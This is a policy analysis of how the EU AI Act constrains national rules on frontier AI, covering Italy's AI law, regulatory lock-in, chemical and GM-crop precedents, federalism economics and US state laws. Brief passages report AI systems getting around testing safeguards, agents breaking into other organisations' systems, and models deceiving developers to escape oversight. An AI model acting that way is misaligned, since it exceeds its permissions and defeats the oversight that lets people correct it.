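It is also unclear how much Article 3(5) achieves. Under Article 4, children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI, which looks much like a new obligation for chatbot companies. A company could cite Article 3(5) as a reason to ignore the consent rule, and an Italian judge would have to decide which provision prevails. Article 3(5) also limits only this law, so a later Italian parliament could still impose new duties.

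The Commission had criticised a preference for Italian data centres, but one Senate amendment went further and required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, except in military operations abroad. The lower house deleted this requirement in June 2025. If it had survived, Italy might have had to notify the bill again, because the directive requires a new notification when a state makes a technical rule significantly stricter.

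### What the Italian case means for frontier safeguards

The objection about the professions best indicates how the Commission would treat national rules on frontier AI. The AI Act places few duties on systems that are not high-risk, yet the Commission told Italy to remove its limits on how lawyers, accountants and other professionals use them. This supports the complaint in *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* that the Act displaces national rules on more matters than it regulates itself. If the Commission objects to national limits where the Act imposes few duties, it would almost certainly object to a national licence for frontier models, which the EU already regulates in detail.

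The Commission's view doesn't bind the courts, and it may be too broad. Hogan Lovells treats the opinion as a warning to other member states that the AI Act is maximum harmonisation, but Burelli writes that the Act leaves states enough room that its harmonisation is neither strictly minimum nor strictly maximum. Italy did not adopt the labelling rule, so it did not test the point in court.

Italy kept its limit on how professionals use AI almost unchanged, which shows that a determined government can adopt a rule after the Commission has objected. A national licence for frontier AI would be harder to sustain. A developer shut out of the market would have a reason to sue and the money to do so, whereas few software companies have much reason to sue over how Italian accountants use AI.

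Two parts of the Italian law come closer to frontier safety. Article 3(6) calls for cybersecurity throughout the life of general-purpose models, including specific security controls. The notified draft had a similar provision, and the committee's list includes no objection to it. But Article 3(5) rules out any duty beyond those in the AI Act, so a regulator could not use Article 3(6) to demand better protection against model theft than the Act requires. The Commission's apparent tolerance of this general principle is therefore weak evidence that it would tolerate a binding security duty.

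The other is Article 16, which the Senate added after the opinion. It requires the government to regulate the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI systems. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the rules must set out the rights and obligations of those who train AI, with court orders and penalties to enforce them. Italy has claimed a power to regulate training, which the AI Act probably leaves to the member states, although nothing in Cleary Gottlieb's description concerns loss of control or dangerous capabilities. Jones Day's *Italy’s AI Compliance Push Enters A New Phase* (2026) reports that the government gave preliminary approval to further AI measures in June 2026, so Italy's final rules may differ from what the 2025 law suggests.

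### Would the six draft measures need notification?

A state would almost certainly have to notify the Commission of a draft law requiring a **release licence**, or **outside testing** as a condition of release, because most people use frontier models through online services and the law would target those services. It would probably also have to notify the Commission of a draft law creating a **power of immediate suspension**, but not of each later order against a single model. The directive exempts national measures taken under an EU safeguard clause, but the AI Act has no such clause for models.

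The training permit and the reporting of internal models are more likely to fall outside the directive, because a company that trains a model or uses it only in-house is not yet offering it to anyone online. A permit that also set conditions for releasing the finished model would need notification.

The **ban on developing superintelligence** is the hardest to classify. The directive covers bans on manufacturing a product, but it waives the standstill if the ban doesn't hinder the free movement of products. It is also doubtful whether training a model counts as manufacturing. A careful government would notify the ban and observe the standstill, which would normally delay the ban by six months at most. If the government skipped either step and it turned out to be required, the ban could be unenforceable in its own courts.

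## Whether uniform rules keep weak standards in place

When the Commission tells a government to bring its draft into line with the AI Act, the public loses little if the Act is already strict enough. Critics of maximum harmonisation fear that common rules will be too weak and will stay that way. Their lock-in argument has four premises:

1. The EU may set a standard too low, especially for a new technology. Negotiators agreed on the rules for frontier models in December 2023, when the models were far less capable.
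2. Member states may not exceed the standard on the matters it covers.
3. Raising the standard takes a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, so its opponents win if any one of the three refuses.
4. Since no state can go first, nobody shows that a stricter rule works. Companies also never face the conflicting national rules that might make them accept a stricter common one.

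The argument that uniform rules keep weak standards in place works better for some parts of the AI Act than for others. Because Article 55 sets no numerical limit, the AI Office can expect more precautions as models become more dangerous, without anyone amending the Act. The kind of control is harder to change, because the AI Office can't turn a duty to manage risks into a duty to obtain a licence, however strictly it reads Article 55.

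### Scharpf's trap and Vogel's finding

The best-known version of the third premise comes from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. His paper *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) compares German federalism with the European Community, the EU's predecessor. In both, central decisions needed the unanimous or nearly unanimous consent of the constituent governments. A government that expected to lose from a reform could therefore block it or demand compensation.

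This becomes a trap once governments have adopted a common rule. Before then, each government keeps its own rule if talks fail. Afterwards, failed talks leave the common rule in force, so a government that likes it has no reason to compromise, and one that dislikes it can't replace it with its own.

Weak EU standards are easier to replace than they were in the 1980s, because the Council now adopts most internal market laws by qualified majority. At least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree. No single government can block a stricter AI Act, but four can if they represent more than 35% of the population. The Commission can also prevent a change by not proposing it.

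David Vogel, an American political scientist, was more hopeful. In *Trading Up* (1995), he found that trade between rich countries had often raised product standards. California, for example, set strict limits on car exhaust, and manufacturers met them in order to sell there. They then had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere, and other American states and the federal government followed. In Europe, Germany pressed for cleaner cars in the 1980s, with some support from German manufacturers that already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in the United States.

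Scharpf partly agreed in his later work. He argued in the 1990s that governments agree more easily on strict rules for products than for production methods, because a strict country can keep out products it considers dangerous. Exporters elsewhere may then prefer a single strict rule to losing access to that country's market.

That mechanism depends on the strict country's power to close its market, which maximum harmonisation removes. Vogel's finding is therefore good evidence that the EU can set a high standard when it first harmonises a product, but weaker evidence that the standard will keep rising afterwards.

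### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and food-can linings, can interfere with hormones. In March 2010 Denmark announced a ban on it in materials that touch food for children under three, using the safeguard clause in EU law on food packaging. The ban took effect in July. At the end of June, France suspended sales of baby bottles containing the chemical.

In September 2010 EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, concluded that no new evidence justified lowering the safe daily intake of bisphenol A. The Commission nevertheless banned the chemical in plastic baby bottles throughout the EU in January 2011, citing the precautionary principle. Manufacturers had to stop making the bottles in March and shops had to stop selling them in June, less than a year after the Danish ban took effect.

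The EU was much slower to ban bisphenol A in other food packaging. France passed a law in December 2012 that extended its ban to all food packaging from January 2015. The EU tightened its limits in 2018 but still allowed the chemical in most packaging. In April 2023, EFSA cut the safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000. The EU adopted a general ban in December 2024, which has applied to most products since July 2026, more than eleven years after the French ban took effect. Some uses may continue until January 2028.

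France had more freedom here than the hypothetical member state has with frontier models, because the EU had detailed harmonised rules for plastics but no comparable rules for most can coatings.

### PFAS

PFAS are more than 10,000 fluorinated chemicals that repel water and grease. They break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals", and some damage health. Denmark banned them in paper and cardboard food packaging from July 2020. The EU's new packaging regulation began limiting them in food packaging six years later, in August 2026. The Commission's 2022 proposal for that regulation had no such limit, and the Parliament pressed for one.

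France has banned PFAS in most clothing, shoes, cosmetics and ski wax since January 2026, and Denmark banned them in clothing and shoes in July 2026. The EU has dealt with parts of the problem separately, for instance by adopting limits on PFAS in firefighting foam in 2025 and by restricting one subgroup, PFHxA and related substances, in consumer clothing from October 2026.

The largest measure, a restriction on nearly all PFAS at once, is unfinished. Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway (which follows EU chemicals law without being a member) asked the European Chemicals Agency for it in January 2023. The agency received more than 5,600 comments. In August 2025 the five governments completed a revised proposal, which considers letting some industries keep using PFAS if they control their emissions. The agency planned to consult the public on the economic assessment in early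 2026 and have both of its scientific committees finish by the end of the year. After that, the Commission still has to draft the restriction and put it to a vote of the member states. The process will have taken well over four years even if nothing else delays it.

The REACH restriction process is slow, but the five governments could at least start it. REACH gives each member state the right to submit a restriction proposal, which the agency must then assess. The AI Act gives no such right to a state that wants stricter duties for frontier models. A majority of ministers in the Council can ask the Commission for a proposal, and so can the Parliament, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons.

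### Genetically modified crops

The EU authorised MON 810, the maize in *Fidenato*, in 1998. Austria banned it the following year under a safeguard clause, and several other states later did the same. The Commission considered some of these bans unjustified and proposed making the states lift them, but ministers voted down its proposals in 2005 and 2009.

Decisions on new crops were also delayed. In February 2014, 19 of the then 28 governments opposed another maize, known as 1507, whose developer had applied for authorisation in 2001. This was not enough to reject it under the voting rules of the time, so the Commission could still authorise it.

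The EU ended the deadlock by returning power to the states. The Commission proposed an opt-out in July 2010, and the legislators adopted it as Directive 2015/412 in March 2015. A state can ask the company to exclude its territory from the authorisation. If the company refuses, the state can restrict cultivation on grounds such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, as long as these don't contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risks. By the deadline of October 2015, 17 states had opted out for their whole territory. Belgium had opted out only for Wallonia, and the United Kingdom only for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

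Austria, which had lost two court cases over Upper Austria's draft law, could now keep the crops out without presenting new scientific evidence or showing a specific local problem. This is the clearest evidence that the EU can loosen maximum harmonisation when enough member states strongly oppose it.

The precedent is less useful for released AI models than for their training. The directive lets member states restrict the growing of genetically modified crops, but not the sale of authorised food and animal feed made from them. When the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for food and feed in 2015, the Parliament rejected it, partly because it would have disrupted the internal market. Training a model is like growing maize in that both happen at a particular site, while selling access to a finished model is more like selling the maize. The AI Act probably already leaves the regulation of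 training to member states.

### Did the national bans cause the EU rules?

A national ban can come before an EU rule without causing it, since the same scientific evidence or public alarm may have led to both. The baby bottles are the strongest evidence that national bans can lead to an EU rule. EFSA had found no reason to change its advice, so new science can't explain why the Commission acted within months of the Danish and French bans. The Commission also had to respond to national measures that divided the market. However, Canada had already acted against such bottles, and other materials were readily available, so the EU might well have acted a year or two later even without the national bans.

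EFSA's 2023 assessment was probably the immediate cause of the EU's decision on food packaging in general. The French ban may have made that decision easier by giving manufacturers eight years to develop other linings, but it had not persuaded the EU by itself. Denmark's ban on PFAS in paper packaging may have helped in a similar way. As with the Danish limits on nitrites, the EU moved towards the stricter state's rules, but other developments could explain the change.

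National governments wrote the proposal to restrict nearly all PFAS, and the EU needed the opt-out for crops only because states would not accept the authorised maize. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the fourth premise. National action often speeds up EU rules and occasionally forces them, although the result can be milder than the national ban, as it was for ammonium salts in insulation.

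The states in these cases used a safeguard clause, a gap in the EU's rules or a right to start an EU procedure. A state that wants stricter rules for released frontier models has almost none of these options, so it has to persuade other states before it can show them how stricter rules work in practice. The record on chemicals therefore gives too hopeful a picture of how the AI Act might improve.

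### Ways to tighten the AI Act

The Commission can change some parts of the Act without a full amendment. The table shows the main routes for frontier models.

| Route | Steps | Time | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on the systemic-risk threshold | The Commission consults national experts and adopts the act; the Parliament or the Council may object | Three months for objections, or six if either institution asks | Which models carry the heavier duties |
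| New Code of Practice | Experts draft it with developers and others; the Commission assesses it; companies choose whether to sign | About nine months for the first Code | What signatories promise to do |
| Binding common rules in place of the Code | The AI Office finds the Code inadequate; the Commission drafts rules; a committee of member states votes | No fixed period | How every developer must carry out the existing duties |
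| Scheduled review | The Commission evaluates the Act and reports | Every year for the list of prohibited practices; by August 2028 for the AI Office's powers; by August 2029 for the whole Act | Nothing directly, but it can lead to a proposal |
| Full amendment | The Commission proposes; the Parliament and the Council agree | About eight months for the 2026 amendment; more than three years for the original Act | Anything the treaties allow |

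A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts, under a power the legislators have given it, to supplement a law or change its less essential parts. Article 51(3) lets the Commission use delegated acts to adjust the threshold of 10^25 operations, or add other measures of capability, as technology changes. This could extend the heavier duties to a dangerous model that needed less computing power to train, but it would not add duties for frontier models that already exceed the threshold. The Commission could also raise the threshold and free some older models from those duties.

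The Code can do more for safety. A new version could, for instance, ask for more outside testing or stronger isolation of test environments, and companies would only have to sign it. Its weakness is that companies can refuse to sign. Meta refused the first Code, and others could refuse a stricter one.

The legislators originally allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but they removed that power in 2026. They explained in the recitals that codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission may still adopt common rules that bind every developer if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. Those rules can only spell out the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so they could probably set how thorough outside testing must be, but they could not create a licensing requirement.

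The EU would need a full amendment to introduce a licence, a ban on superintelligence or a clear duty to report internal models. The reviews make an amendment more likely because they require the Commission to consider the question, but it can propose one at any time without waiting for 2028 or 2029.

### What happened when the EU amended the Act

The 2026 amendment is the only evidence so far of how the legislators change the Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council agreed on 29 June, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July. That is fast for EU legislation, and it refutes the strongest version of the third premise, that common rules are nearly impossible to change.

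But the legislators faced a deadline. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, as were many national authorities. If the legislators had missed the date, companies would have faced duties they were not ready for. A government that wants stricter rules for frontier models has no such deadline to help it, because the existing rules continue if talks fail.

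The delay also supports the lock-in argument. The legislators postponed the duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months, and those for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, in all 27 states. A state that disagreed might argue from *Ratti* that it could apply its own rules in the meantime, as Italy could with varnishes until its deadline. But the AI Act is already in force, so the Commission would probably object, and a national rule that expired in December 2027 would hardly be worth defending in court.

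The changes also disappointed critics who find the Act too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels mainly gave itself more time. If she is right, the EU can change dates more easily than substance, and lock-in can preserve rules that are too strict as well as ones that are too weak.

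The new ban on systems that generate abusive sexual images is the best evidence against the lock-in argument. The Commission had not proposed it, but the Parliament and the national governments both added it during the negotiations, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real people around New Year 2026. The ban took effect about a year after the scandal began.

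No state had to get a derogation first. National action played a small background role, since Italy's data protection authority had blocked one "nudification" app under the GDPR in October 2025, but public outrage seems to have mattered far more.

Most of what made that ban easy does not apply to frontier safeguards. The images had identifiable victims, hardly anyone defended the apps, and legislators could attach the ban to an amendment already under negotiation. The victims of an engineered pandemic would appear only after the safeguard had failed, and a licence would impose costs on companies whose models much of the European economy uses. The ban suggests that the EU can respond quickly to visible harm, but that is only limited reassurance if the first serious harm could be a catastrophe.

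The amendment also widens central supervision, which could help or hinder stronger protection. A determined AI Office can now enforce the existing duties strictly against a developer's chatbot as well as its model, so protection could improve without new legislation. However, fewer national authorities will investigate frontier developers, so fewer will have first-hand evidence that the rules are too weak.

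### Governments look above the national level

Several governments that want firmer control of frontier AI have turned to international statements instead of national laws. On 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed leaders and ministers from 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them.

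The signatories noted that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. They made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
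- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

The first demand is close to the imagined member state's draft measure on outside testing, and it goes further than the AI Act, which lets developers do much of the testing themselves. But the signatories addressed the demand to companies and did not say who would make the testing mandatory.

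In her annual speech to the Parliament on 16 September, von der Leyen had called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and planned to bring leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks, as Soares and Jahangir report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (2026). She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Members of the Parliament gave her a mixed response, and sceptics pointed out in Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) that most leading developers are based outside Europe.

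Von der Leyen's plans did not include new law for frontier models. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists talks with the laboratories, work with partners on evaluation, verification and early warning, and support for industrial AI, but no change to the AI Act. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) also asked member states for a "pact against gold-plating". That request mainly concerns directives, but a Commission campaigning against extra national rules is unlikely to welcome such rules on AI.

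On 9 November nine countries and nine companies signed a more detailed text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The countries include France, Finland and the Netherlands, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. The developers promised to put in place ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". The AI Act does not cover most of this. The signatories also promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to keep a shared public repository.

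A declaration can cover such matters quickly because it is not legally binding. The developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

The obvious reason for these governments to act internationally is the one they gave, that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. Canada and Japan signed the Paris Declaration even though EU law doesn't restrict their domestic choices, so a government's signature doesn't mean that EU law drove it to the international level. The Dutch government signed both texts but saw no merit in a national ban on superintelligence, so its support for international control doesn't show that it would have adopted stricter rules at home.

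The push for an international agreement has continued since the American midterm elections. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the EU hopes a weakened President Trump will make a global pact more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, is pursuing a pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Campaigners have asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. A global pact could give the EU a reason to tighten the AI Act, but it could take years and depends on governments that have so far not taken part.

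The EU could act sooner on its own. The eight member states whose leaders signed the September statement by its first day, including Germany and Spain, have about 38% of the EU's population. If they vote together, they can block a weaker AI Act in the Council, but passing a stricter one would take 15 states with 65% of the population. Adding France, which signed in Paris, would bring them to about 53%, and they would still need at least six more governments and a majority in the Parliament. The Commission would first have to propose the stricter act, and its president has already signed the call for mandatory testing.

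## Whether national experiments would help against catastrophic risk

The lock-in argument assumes that if one state could go first, the others would learn from it. US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis expressed this hope in 1932, when he wrote that a single courageous state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Economists have since worked out when such laboratories are useful. Frontier AI is a difficult subject for such experiments because countries share the danger and catastrophes are too rare to judge a policy by counting them.

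### When local rules beat uniform ones

In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (2001), the American economist Wallace Oates finds that the level of government that should set pollution standards depends on where the harm falls. In the formulas below, Qᵢ is environmental quality in place i, eᵢ is the pollution from that place, and E is the total pollution from all places. The last column applies the idea to AI.

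| Where the harm falls | Formula | Example | Who should set the standard | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, whatever the source | Qᵢ = f(E) | Greenhouse gases | The central government | A frontier model released worldwide |
| Only at the source | Qᵢ = g(eᵢ) | Local drinking water | Each local government | A ministry's own use of a chatbot |
| At the source and, unevenly, elsewhere | Qᵢ = h(e₁, …, eₙ) | Acid rain | Local governments with some central intervention, but usually not one uniform standard | An accident in a training data centre |

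*Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a model by Besley and Coate that compares local and central decisions. In the model, local decisions let each community have the amount of protection it wants, but each community ignores the benefits to its neighbours. Local decisions are therefore better when these spillovers are weak, and central decisions are better when they are strong.

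A released model has very strong spillovers, so the theory favours an EU rule, though it supports a floor much more clearly than a ceiling. A government that ignores its neighbours' safety will protect people too little, and minimum harmonisation would correct that while letting a cautious state set stricter rules. To justify maximum harmonisation, the EU needs another reason, such as the cost of 27 different rules for companies and their customers.

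The case for local rules also depends on assumptions. Oates's simplest version requires governments to pursue their residents' welfare. The models where competition between governments works well also assume that governments are too small to influence the market for capital, don't act strategically towards their neighbours, and can choose from a full range of taxes. Without these conditions, governments may compete for investment by lowering their standards. That is a real possibility for AI training, since a government that badly wants a data centre may not scrutinise closely what happens inside it. The AI Act probably leaves the regulation of training to member states, so it doesn't stop them from being too lax either.

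### Why governments wait for each other

Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, explained why politicians who want to be re-elected may try too few new policies. The first government to try a policy pays for the experiment and takes the blame if it fails, while other governments can copy the policy if it succeeds.

*The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation* tested how elections affect policy experiments, using American welfare reforms from 1978 to 2007. Governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election, which fits the idea that elections discourage risk. However, governors with little electoral support experimented more than popular ones, so politicians with less to lose may take more risks.

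*On the Incentives to Experiment in Federations* (2005) presents a more hopeful model, in which politicians who compete for federal office may innovate to prove their ability, possibly more often than politicians in a unitary state. This motive is probably weaker in the EU, where voters don't directly elect the president of the Commission.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two districts that each choose a policy and decide whether to experiment with it at a cost *k*. With probability *p*, the experiment succeeds and raises the policy's value by 1. Each district then sees both results and can switch to its neighbour's policy, though that policy may suit it less well.

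Suppose *p* is 0.5, *k* is 0.3 and the districts want the same thing. A district on its own would experiment, because it expects to gain 0.5 for a cost of 0.3. But if its neighbour is already experimenting, its own experiment helps it only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is 0.25, so the expected gain is less than the cost and the district waits. Two experiments would give the districts a total net gain of 0.9, compared with 0.7 from one.

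Callander and Harstad found that districts may respond by making their policies less useful to each other, so that a neighbour has to run its own experiment instead of copying. For example, a state might design a testing rule around its own national laboratory so that other countries could not easily adopt it. Both districts would be better off if they agreed not to do this, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement.

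A central government can improve outcomes by imposing one policy on every district after the experiments. The districts then compete to have their own policy chosen, which can make them experiment more and choose policies that suit their neighbours. In the model, this helps most clearly when each experiment is more likely to fail than to succeed. However, one district may have to give up a successful policy that suited it better than the imposed one.

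The EU harmonised its rules for frontier AI before any member state had tried a stricter rule. States can't begin competing to write the EU's rule once it exists and they aren't allowed to depart from it. The EU could start such a competition by letting a few states try different safeguards and promising to choose among them later.

More states don't necessarily mean more experiments. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, finds that a larger number of local governments favours central experimentation, because each has more neighbours to copy. But local experimentation can have the advantage when there are more possible policies, because a central government in this model tries only one at a time. Both conditions apply to frontier AI in the EU, where 27 member states could copy one another and many safeguards are untested.

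In Callander and Harstad's model, governments can see whether an experiment has succeeded. This assumption is reasonable for a welfare reform, but not for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### How long it takes to see fewer accidents

Suppose that a lax rule leaves each state with a 2% chance of a serious AI accident every year, and that a strict rule halves this to 1%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test that would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time if there were none. The standard formula gives the number of state-years (one state observed for one year) that they need under each rule:

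n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

With 27 states divided evenly between the two rules, the experiment would need about 4,600 state-years, half under each rule, and would take about 170 years. If only three states adopted the strict rule, it would take more than 320 years. Testing a rule that removed nine tenths of the danger would still take about 40 years with an even division.

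The researchers would also have to watch many accidents happen over the 170 years, with about 46 expected under the lax rule and 23 under the strict one. Nobody would wait for that evidence if each accident could kill thousands of people.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats each state's accidents as independent. If one released model helps someone start a pandemic, all 27 states suffer in the same year, including those with the strict rule. The comparison could then show no benefit even if the strict states had prevented several attacks that would have started on their own territory.

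Comparisons between member states could also miss the effect of a successful rule. If a developer fixed a dangerous fault to comply with a Danish rule and sold the safer model everywhere, accidents would fall in strict and lax states alike. Researchers comparing Denmark with Germany would find no difference and might conclude that the Danish rule had failed.

### What a state could learn within a few years

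A state could still learn whether a safeguard achieves its immediate purpose. Suppose in one frontier model out of five, outside testers would find a serious fault that the developer had missed. If they tested 15 models, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one such fault. That could take a year or two instead of a century. The authority should also record whether the developer fixed each fault, because finding a fault does not by itself protect anyone.

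Incident reporting is similarly easy to check. An authority could compare the reports it receives with incidents that journalists, victims and former employees describe, and see how many the companies left out. It could also check how quickly reports arrive and whether they contain enough detail to act on. To test a power of immediate suspension, it could run a drill with a developer and measure how long it takes to shut off access.

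The burdens of a national rule appear sooner than its other effects. Within a year or so, a government could know how many staff a licence requires, how long it delays a release, and whether companies withhold models from the country. That information would be useful both to opponents of the rule, who might otherwise exaggerate the burdens, and to supporters, who might overlook them.

American pollution policy shows how much learning from local experiments can matter. In *Environmental Federalism*, Oates describes how state and local governments tried various systems of emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. The trials exposed faults in the designs but also showed that trading worked. Oates doubts that the United States would have introduced its national trading scheme for sulphur dioxide in 1990 without these trials.

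But polluters emit sulphur every day, so governments could measure the result directly. Finding more faults in AI models wouldn't prove that catastrophes had become less likely. Developers might learn to pass the tests without making their models safer, or the testers might look for the wrong dangers. An experiment with outside testing can therefore show fairly quickly that a safeguard is useless, but it can't prove that a promising one is sufficient.

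### The case for a common rule

The shortage of specialists that favours a single enforcer also counts against 27 national experiments. A state with three good evaluators might run one careful test of biological risks, but it could hardly also run a licensing system. A badly conducted test that found no danger could even do harm, by reassuring the public without good reason.

A common rule may also have more influence outside the EU. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) examined how the Commission's draft AI Act might spread abroad. Companies might sell their EU-compliant products in other countries too, because making a separate version would cost more, and other governments might copy the rules. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the Act.

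They identify five conditions that make companies more likely to sell one version everywhere:

- The EU's market is large and attractive to multinational firms.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- It has the capacity to write and enforce good rules.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or less useful.
- Separate versions are expensive, especially if the developer has to split them early in development.

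Market size and regulatory capacity clearly favour an EU rule over a national one. A single text is also easier for a foreign parliament to copy than a collection of national laws.

A single state's rule could still affect users elsewhere, though, because separate versions of a model are expensive. If a Danish rule required a change early in a model's training, a developer that wanted to stay in Denmark might make the change for everybody. If the rule only required a filter on the finished chatbot, the developer could switch the filter on for Danish users alone. National rules about how a developer trains or tests a model are therefore more likely to spread than rules about what users may do with it, if the state's market is worth keeping.

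Siegmann and Anderljung also point out that the EU's influence makes it more important to get the rules right. If the EU exports a rule with a serious gap, companies and governments elsewhere may adopt the gap too.

### What variety adds

Different national rules can hedge against such a mistake. For example, if three regulators each had a 20% chance of overlooking a particular danger and made their mistakes independently, the chance that all three overlooked it would be only 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single regulator.

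Whether national experiments help depends on how the danger spreads. If one regulator's discovery makes the developer fix the model everywhere, everyone is protected unless all three regulators miss the fault, a 0.8% chance. Outside testing seems closer to this case, because a fault found in Paris is also present in Lisbon. But if a dangerous model can get out through a single careless country, protection fails when any of the three regulators makes a mistake, a chance of about 49%. Licensing seems closer to this second case, because a model refused in Paris can still be on sale in Lisbon.

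If member states can only add to the AI Act, the protection the AI Office provides stays in place. A model that France refused but Portugal accepted would still have to meet the EU's requirements. Extra national licences might achieve little, but they should not increase catastrophic risk much unless they drive developers to places with laxer rules or take experts away from the AI Office.

The hedge also requires regulators who think differently. Three authorities that hired the same testing company and used its standard test would probably make the same mistakes.

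Variety in rules can also give governments bargaining power, as California's exhaust limits did. But companies can threaten to withhold a model or move a data centre, and a group of large states would be much better able to resist such threats than a small state.

### California and New York

American states can regulate frontier developers until Congress or a court stops them, so they offer a comparison with the EU. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the law has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and is due to apply from January 2027. Amendments brought it much closer to California's law.

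| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same developers |
| Safety plan | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
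| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

California also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. That is a mild version of the imagined member state's fourth measure. Neither law requires a licence before release or lets the state order an immediate suspension, so they can't show how the stricter draft measures would work.

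Both states weakened earlier plans. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required independent audits and the ability to shut models down. SB 53 kept the idea of a safety plan but relies mainly on disclosure. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments dropped this ban and borrowed most of California's approach, but kept a shorter reporting deadline and added the new office.

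This convergence is the opposite of what Callander and Harstad predict for states that act independently, but it fits their model of states that expect a national rule later. A simpler explanation is that companies wanted one set of duties and New York's governor agreed. Either way, regulators can learn less from two similar laws than from two different ones. They may learn little even from the difference in deadlines, because a developer that has to inform New York within 72 hours will already have a report ready for California.

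There are few results so far. Large developers have published safety plans. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI disputed this. California's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027.

That summary may also omit incidents that most interest the public. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape oversight. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 apparently injured nobody, so SB 53 might not have required their developers to report the break-ins. A European state that wants to learn from near misses would need a broader definition.

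### Federal efforts to override state laws

By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the main attempts to override them so far. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sought comments on a draft statement that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

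Colorado shows how such pressure can end an experiment early. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, mainly about discrimination, and then postponed it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled or the law had taken effect, the governor signed a milder replacement. The original law therefore produced no evidence about its benefits or costs.

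Congress has considered a narrower override for frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have combined the override with federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These duties resemble California's, so California's law may already have influenced the federal draft. Critics still feared weaker rules. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the campaigner Sacha Haworth said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

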